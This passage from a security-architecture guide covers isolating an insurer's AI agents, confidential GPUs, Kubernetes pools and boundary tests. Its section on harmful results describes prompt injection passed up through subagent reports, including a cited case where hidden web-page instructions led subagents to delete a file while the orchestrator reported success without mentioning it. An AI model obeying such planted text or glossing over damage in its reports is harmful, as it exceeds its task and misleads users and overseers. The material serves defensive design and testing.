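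Teams should ask the same question about other products. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi PARL and AgentSpawn, which create subagents as they work, have no public explanation of how they isolate each one. OpenShell can run its sandboxes in containers or virtual machines, and subagents that run code should use virtual machines.

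### Does the orchestrator need the TEE?

The choice of which components to run in a TEE should depend on which ones handle secrets. The orchestrator's greater influence is not by itself a reason to run it in a TEE and its subagents in containers.

Suppose the insurer uses several agents to review a disputed claim and runs them on rented machines whose provider is not allowed to see medical data. One subagent reads the claimant's full medical file and reports whether the treatment matches the diagnosis. Another looks up published treatment guidelines. The orchestrator holds no credentials and receives only a claim number and the subagents' short answers.

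The rule would put the claim number and the short answers in a TEE and leave the medical file in a container, where the provider could read it. The table gives a better arrangement.

| Component | What it handles | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Claim number and short answers | Container if it can't run code; a CVM if the answers are confidential too |
| Medical-file subagent | The full medical file | CVM, with a confidential GPU for the model it uses |
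| Guideline subagent | Public web pages | Container if it only reads and returns text; its own kernel if it can run code |
| Agent platform | Policy and database credentials | A CVM separate from the agents |

The platform needs a CVM because its database password gives access to the medical files. An orchestrator without credentials still needs policy checks, since it can ask the medical-file subagent for things the task doesn't require. For example, the platform could refuse any request that concerns a different claimant.

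The rule works well when only the orchestrator handles secrets. If subagents look up public share prices while the orchestrator compares them with a confidential takeover plan, the orchestrator and its model server need the TEE and the subagents don't. The subagents' instructions then have to leave out the name of the takeover target, or request prices for many companies at once.

### Harmful results returned upwards

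A sandbox limits what a subagent can reach, but the subagent's report still goes to the orchestrator, so malicious text from a web page or log can arrive in a summary that the orchestrator would normally trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the connection between agents, because the hijacked agent passes on the attacker's instructions in its normal messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for such attacks. One technique is to format a subagent's report like a system message, so that the receiving agent gives it more weight.

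A hijacked subagent can also do damage and still return a good answer. In a test case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for Python advice from a web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One subagent deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator had another subagent check the answer, but that subagent read the same page and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file.

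The second subagent was a poor check because it was exposed to the same attack as the first. A record kept by the platform would have shown the deletion regardless of what the subagents reported. It would have been better still to give neither subagent permission to delete files, since they didn't need it to read a web page.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent that reviews other agents' work fails. In the system tested, a researcher agent gathered information, a validator agent approved or rejected each action, and an executor carried out approved actions on a database of emails. The tasks included 24 unsafe ones, which the team ran three times. To simulate a complete takeover of the validator, the team replaced it with a program that approved everything.

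Without further checks, every unsafe action went ahead. None did when the executor also required a signed approval and checked a separate policy. In tests against an attacker who had stolen the signing key, the signature check alone stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign any approval, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. Signatures are still useful against attackers without the key, but they show only who approved an action, not whether the policy allows it.

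The policy in the main test came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. They repeated the test with a short list of permitted actions, written without those labels, and again no unsafe action got through. The second result is more convincing, though the same team wrote the list and the tasks. A company with thousands of possible actions will find it harder to write a complete list.

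The researchers also hid a forged approval in a document. This caused the validator to reject 49% of the legitimate tasks, though it didn't approve any unsafe ones. Adding a model to remove such claims from the validator's input cut these rejections to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them. Filters like this one are therefore useful for keeping a system working, as long as something else enforces the limits.

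Restricting the format of reports also helps. The checkout's log subagent could return an error code from a fixed list, a count and a start time, and the platform could reject anything else, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into a count. The platform should also lock the format, because *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes attacks that gradually add new text fields to a tool's output. But many tasks need free text, and for those the orchestrator should receive a short summary, never the full transcript.

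A report in the right format can still be false. If an attacker fills the logs with fake errors, even an uncompromised log subagent may report that the latest software version is broken. The orchestrator then recommends rolling back to an older version, perhaps one with a known security flaw. The policy may allow this because rolling back is a normal response to an outage. The rollback should therefore require approval from an engineer who has checked evidence from outside the logs.

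### Attestation across a chain of agents

Omega can give the user one report on all its agents because they run on one platform. This is much harder when agents run on different machines or belong to different companies. Suppose the insurer attests an outside medical reviewer's agent, which attests a translation agent, which attests a dictionary tool. The insurer has checked only the reviewer's agent and has to trust that agent and the translation agent to have each checked the next one properly.

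Forough and colleagues found no TEE design that combines such checks into a single check the user can rely on. Even if every machine in the chain runs approved code, attestation can't show that the task stayed the same. The insurer may ask whether a treatment was necessary, and the reviewer's agent may then ask the next agent for the claimant's whole medical history. Both requests are ordinary text, so neither changes the attestation measurements.

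*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes subagents that call a tool with a credential identifying the software but not the user who asked for the work. Several recent proposals would record the whole chain of delegation, reduce permissions at each step and tie them to one task. The paper calls this approach an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

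*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the records investigators need after something goes wrong. Each company's software, not its model, signs a hash of every output and a record of who delegated the work. In a simple chain of signatures, only the company receiving the work signs the record, so someone who steals that company's key could falsely claim that the insurer had given it a task. Requiring the insurer's signature as well prevents this. The signatures can show who released a report and who requested it, but not whether the report is true.

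Until better methods exist, the insurer should use only short chains of agents for confidential data. Its own platform can attest each subagent before sending it any data, instead of accepting another agent's assurance. If an outside agent passes work to others that the insurer can't check, the insurer should send that agent only what it would be willing to show all of them.

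## Building and testing the tiers in one cluster

The insurer now runs a model for its developers, a payroll plugin, several agents, and claims assistants for its own staff and for smaller insurers. One Kubernetes cluster can hold all of these if each workload runs in its own pool, a group of machines with the same setup. The insurer also covers a defence supplier, and some of that supplier's claims files are classified Secret. Those files go on separate machines in an approved building, with their own network, administrators and key broker.

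### Two GPU servers for one server's work

NVIDIA's limits on confidential mode determine most of the layout. Version 1.0.0 of its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, released in May 2026, starts each pod inside its own CVM. Every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode, and a CVM gets either one GPU or all of them. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* says that a machine set up this way can't run ordinary GPU containers. The medical letters and the developers' model therefore need separate servers, however few GPUs each uses.

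The insurer also has to rent whole physical servers, because NVIDIA doesn't support installing this software inside a virtual machine.

The larger workloads use the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. One H200 has room for 21 conversations of 8,000 tokens. The claims assistants need extra capacity because confidential mode slows them down. The largest throughput loss Wang and colleagues measured on a single H100 was 17%. With that loss, two GPUs' worth of work would need 2 / 0.83 = 2.4 GPUs, which rounds up to three.

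| Workload | Peak load | GPUs without confidential mode | GPUs in this cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' model | 40 conversations | 2 | 2 |
| Agents that see no medical data | 20 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Small models for five departments | Five MIG instances | 1 | 1 |
| The insurer's own claims assistant | 40 conversations | 2 | 3, confidential |
| Customers' claims assistant | 40 conversations | 2 | 3, confidential |
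| Total | | 8 | 10 |

The cluster has ten machines, and four more stand outside it.

| Pool | Machines | What runs there | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | One server with eight H200s | Developers', agents' and departments' models | Four GPUs and two MIG instances |
| Confidential GPU | One server with eight H200s | Six CVMs with one GPU each | Two GPUs |
| Sandbox | Three CPU servers | The payroll plugin and agents that run code, each in a microVM | One server, in case another fails |
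| Platform | Two CPU servers with Intel TDX | The agent platform, credential broker and medical-file subagent, in separate CVMs | One server, in case the other fails |
| Cluster control | Three small servers | Kubernetes' own software | One server, in case another fails |
| Key release, outside the cluster | Two small servers | The verifier and key broker, which the security team runs | One server, in case the other fails |
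| Classified, outside the cluster | One server with two H200s and one CPU server | The language model, embedding model and index | None |

Without confidential mode, all the GPU work in the cluster would exactly fill one server. At the $3 per GPU per hour assumed earlier, one server costs about $210,000 a year and two cost about $420,000. Of the extra $210,000, about $53,000 pays for the slowdown and $158,000 for six idle GPUs. The insurer also needs a licence, because NVIDIA allows free use of confidential computing only for research and trials.

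If the confidential server breaks, the four idle GPUs in the other server can't take over while that server is running ordinary work. Administrators would first have to stop the developers' and departments' models and remove the host's GPU driver. Switching modes takes a minute or two, but NVIDIA warns that its software doesn't move users' workloads off the machine first. The insurer should rehearse the changeover, or pay for a second confidential server if the claims assistants can't be down for an hour.

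Renting machines with one GPU each would avoid idle GPUs. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* describes such machines with a single 80 GB H100, but the insurer's model would leave no room in that memory for even one conversation. Messenger and Kularathna also list machines with the 96 GB RTX Pro 6000, which has room for the model and six conversations. The two claims assistants would then need seven GPUs each, 14 in total, before allowing for the slowdown. Renting 14 of these machines could still be cheaper than renting a server with eight H200s, depending on the price.

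A larger model, with 400 billion parameters, would change the layout again. At 8 bits, its weights would take 400 GB and need four H200s. In confidential mode, the model's CVM would take all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, so the six existing CVMs would have to stay on another server. The insurer could run two copies of the model in the new CVM, but if it needed only one, four more GPUs would be idle. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 driver notes, Hopper's multi-GPU mode also can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running, so the insurer would have to restart the CVM regularly.

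Memory can also be a limit. A bug in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the CVMs, forces the host to have twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use (NVIDIA, 2025). Six CVMs with 150 GB each would need 1.8 TB instead of 900 GB. Ubuntu 25.10, the host system in NVIDIA's release, includes the fix, but a team using an older system should check for it before ordering the server.

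These limits may change. NVIDIA's draft notes for version 1.1.0 add support for the B300, so the insurer should read the current notes before it buys anything.

### Keeping each workload in its pool

The Kubernetes scheduler picks a machine for each pod. Administrators can label machines, and a pod can require a particular label. Administrators can also taint a machine, which keeps away every pod that lacks a matching toleration. A pod's runtime class determines whether it starts as an ordinary container, in a microVM or in a CVM.

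A label on each GPU server also determines which software NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs there. An ordinary server gets the GPU driver, the Container Toolkit and the program that manages MIG. A confidential server gets none of these, because the driver runs inside the CVM.

The table shows what happens when one of these settings is missing or wrong. It draws on the Kubernetes pages *Runtime Class* and *Taints and Tolerations*, and on NVIDIA's installation guide.

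| Mistake | What happens | Does anyone get an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A pod names no runtime class | It starts in the default runtime, usually an ordinary container | No |
| A pod names a runtime class that doesn't exist | It fails | Yes |
| A pod and its runtime class require conflicting labels | Kubernetes rejects the pod | Yes |
| A new confidential server has no NVIDIA label | It gets the ordinary GPU software by default | Only when a confidential pod can't start |
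| A machine has no taint | Pods from other pools can land on it | No |
| A pod has a toleration but doesn't require a label | It can run in its own pool or on any machine without a taint | No |
| A pod names a machine directly | It skips the scheduler and ignores the usual "NoSchedule" taint | No, unless the machine also has a "NoExecute" taint, which removes the pod |

A missing runtime class is the most dangerous of these mistakes for the payroll plugin. Without one, the plugin shares the host's kernel but still works normally, so nobody notices. The expected result in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is that the cluster refuses a pod with no runtime class. But Kubernetes accepts such a pod by default, so the insurer has to write a rule that rejects it.

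A confidential model server has a second safeguard. If it is launched in an ordinary container by mistake, it can't present evidence from a TEE, and NVIDIA's key broker by default refuses requests for the key that lack this evidence. The model stays encrypted and the service doesn't start. The plugin needs no key to start, so the rule is its only safeguard.

An admission controller enforces such rules by checking each pod before Kubernetes accepts it. For plugins, it should add the microVM runtime class and require a label found only on sandbox machines. It should reject any pod that specifies a different runtime, names a machine directly or mounts the host's files. Kubernetes should reject new pods while the controller is down. Only cluster administrators should be able to edit labels, taints and runtime classes, since anyone who can change them can move a workload.

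Messenger and Kularathna leave admission rules until the last of their three phases. That is too late for this cluster, where one missing line can put a supplier's code in the wrong place. The insurer should have the rules working before it installs its first plugin.

Admission rules don't protect confidential workloads from the administrators who write the rules. NVIDIA warns that environment variables and settings files from the cluster are untrusted unless they arrive as sealed secrets, which only an attested CVM can open. The insurer should therefore build settings such as request logging into the measured image.

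### One test for each boundary

NVIDIA's acceptance tests cover the confidential boundary, so the insurer has to write its own for the others.

| Boundary | Test | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| CVM and key broker | Change one byte of the model server's image and start it | The broker releases the key |
| Separate kernel | Compare the kernel's boot ID inside the plugin's sandbox with the host's | The two match |
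| Credential broker | Search the plugin's sandbox for a specially marked password | The password, or any other credential that works outside the session, is there |
| Outbound limits | Contact a test server that isn't on the allowlist | Any traffic arrives |
| MIG | List the GPUs from one department's container | Anything beyond that department's instance appears |
| Separate customer caches | Send the same new letter from two customers' test accounts | The second account gets its first word much sooner |
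| Agent platform | Have the orchestrator request a different claimant's file | The platform passes the request on |
| Classified search | Plant a marked document above a test user's clearance | Any of its text reaches the model |

Each test needs a control that should succeed, because a broken system can pass by refusing everything. NVIDIA first has an approved pod request a harmless sample key. If the broker releases that key and then refuses the altered image, the refusal is evidence that the broker detected the alteration.

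The test also has to get the altered image's pod to the point where it sends a request to the broker. If the pod still references the original hash, the download fails and the broker never receives a request. The tester has to store the altered image under its new hash, point the pod to it and turn off the admission rule for that one test. The broker should then log the wrong measurement as the reason for refusal, and the test doesn't pass if the request merely times out.

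NVIDIA lists other attempts that "must fail closed", meaning the system denies access when a check fails or can't finish. These include starting with the GPU out of confidential mode, using expired certificate data and opening a command line inside the running pod.

To test the plugin's sandbox, an administrator first puts a password containing a unique phrase in the credential broker's vault. The insurer then replaces the plugin with a program that searches environment variables, files and any memory it can read. The program should find only a token for the current session, and the broker should reject that token once the session ends. Many clusters also give every pod a token for Kubernetes itself, which is easy to overlook. The program can also read the boot ID, a random number that Linux creates each time it starts. If the number matches the host's, the plugin is in an ordinary container.

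The tester should check for outbound connections at the receiving server, because a program can report a failed connection even though data got out. The program should try both the server's name and its IP address. It should also look up an invented name in a domain the insurer controls, since a plugin can hide data in the name it looks up. This test is necessary because Kubernetes accepts network rules even if the cluster's networking software ignores them, so reading the rules doesn't show whether they are enforced.

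The tester first checks that the department's container lists only one MIG instance, then repeats the check with an image that requests every GPU, because some configurations of NVIDIA's toolkit grant such requests. Neither check detects timing leaks between instances.

The cache test can pass by accident if the two accounts' requests go to different GPUs, because each of the three GPUs running the customers' assistant has its own cache. All the requests therefore have to go to the same GPU. At 10,000 tokens per second, a new letter of 8,000 tokens takes 0.8 seconds to process. The first account then sends the letter again as a control, and the response should start much sooner. When the second account sends the same letter, it should wait about 0.8 seconds, as the first account did originally.

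On the classified system, the tester writes an invented report containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, labels the report Secret and asks about it as a user cleared only for Confidential. The tester then has to check the record of which chunks the model received, because the model could have read the report and left the phrase out of its answer. The tester also has to check whether the search still returned its usual ten chunks. A user with the right clearance and need-to-know should be able to find the report. A second invented report, labelled Top Secret, should never enter the index.

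NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the test materials to the hardware supplier or integrator and the solution architects. The insurer can use their tests, but its security team should run them, because the people who built a pool tend to test only for mistakes they thought of.

### When to test again

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the changes that affect attestation. The insurer can add the changes that affect its other boundaries.

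| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| GPU driver, firmware, host kernel or container runtime | Every test in the affected pool; for confidential machines, update the expected measurements before the broker releases production keys |
| CVM image or model server | The altered-image test, and the cache test if customers share the server |
| Verifier or key broker | Both the sample-key test and the altered-image test |
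| New plugin, or a new version of one | The kernel, credential and outbound tests |
| New tenant or a different MIG layout | The GPU test |
| New search software, or a change to labels or clearances | The marked-document test |
| Published attack | The choice of boundary, then any test that the fix affects |

The insurer has to review published attacks separately because every test may still pass. TEE.fail, for example, lets an attacker forge the attestation evidence, and the altered-image test wouldn't detect that. The insurer has to decide whether the attackers it is defending against could carry out the attack and, if so, whether the workload needs a different boundary.

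The insurer should automate the tests, because attackers were already using Copy Fail a day after its disclosure and a week of manual checks would delay the patch. Running the tests every month as well would catch changes that nobody recorded.

NVIDIA advises keeping the old measurements when a CVM image changes, so that administrators can go back to the previous version. The insurer should store them but withdraw their approval, as it would for any retired version. Withdrawing approval doesn't stop a CVM that is already running, so after finding a serious flaw the insurer also has to restart the affected CVMs.

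### Who may accept an exception

If a test fails and the business wants to continue anyway, the person responsible for the data should decide. For medical letters that is the head of claims, and for the payroll it is the head of HR. The cluster's administrators can explain the risk but shouldn't accept it for someone else. Each exception should be in writing, with the failed test, a temporary safeguard and an end date.

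Nobody can accept a risk to another department's data. If an update breaks the payroll plugin's microVM two days before payday, the head of HR might agree to run the plugin in an ordinary container. A kernel flaw could then expose every other workload on the same machine, so the plugin would need one of the three sandbox servers to itself until the microVM is fixed.

Some decisions belong to people outside the insurer. A supplier that keeps its model's weights secret decides which software may receive the key that decrypts them. Contracts may require the insurer to tell customers about an exception or get their consent. Only the official who authorised the classified system can accept the extra risk to it.

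Stopping a service should be easier than approving an exception, so any engineer on duty should be able to stop the broker from releasing keys without waiting for a manager. NVIDIA requires a record of who stopped the releases, why, what it affected and how someone will approve the recovery.
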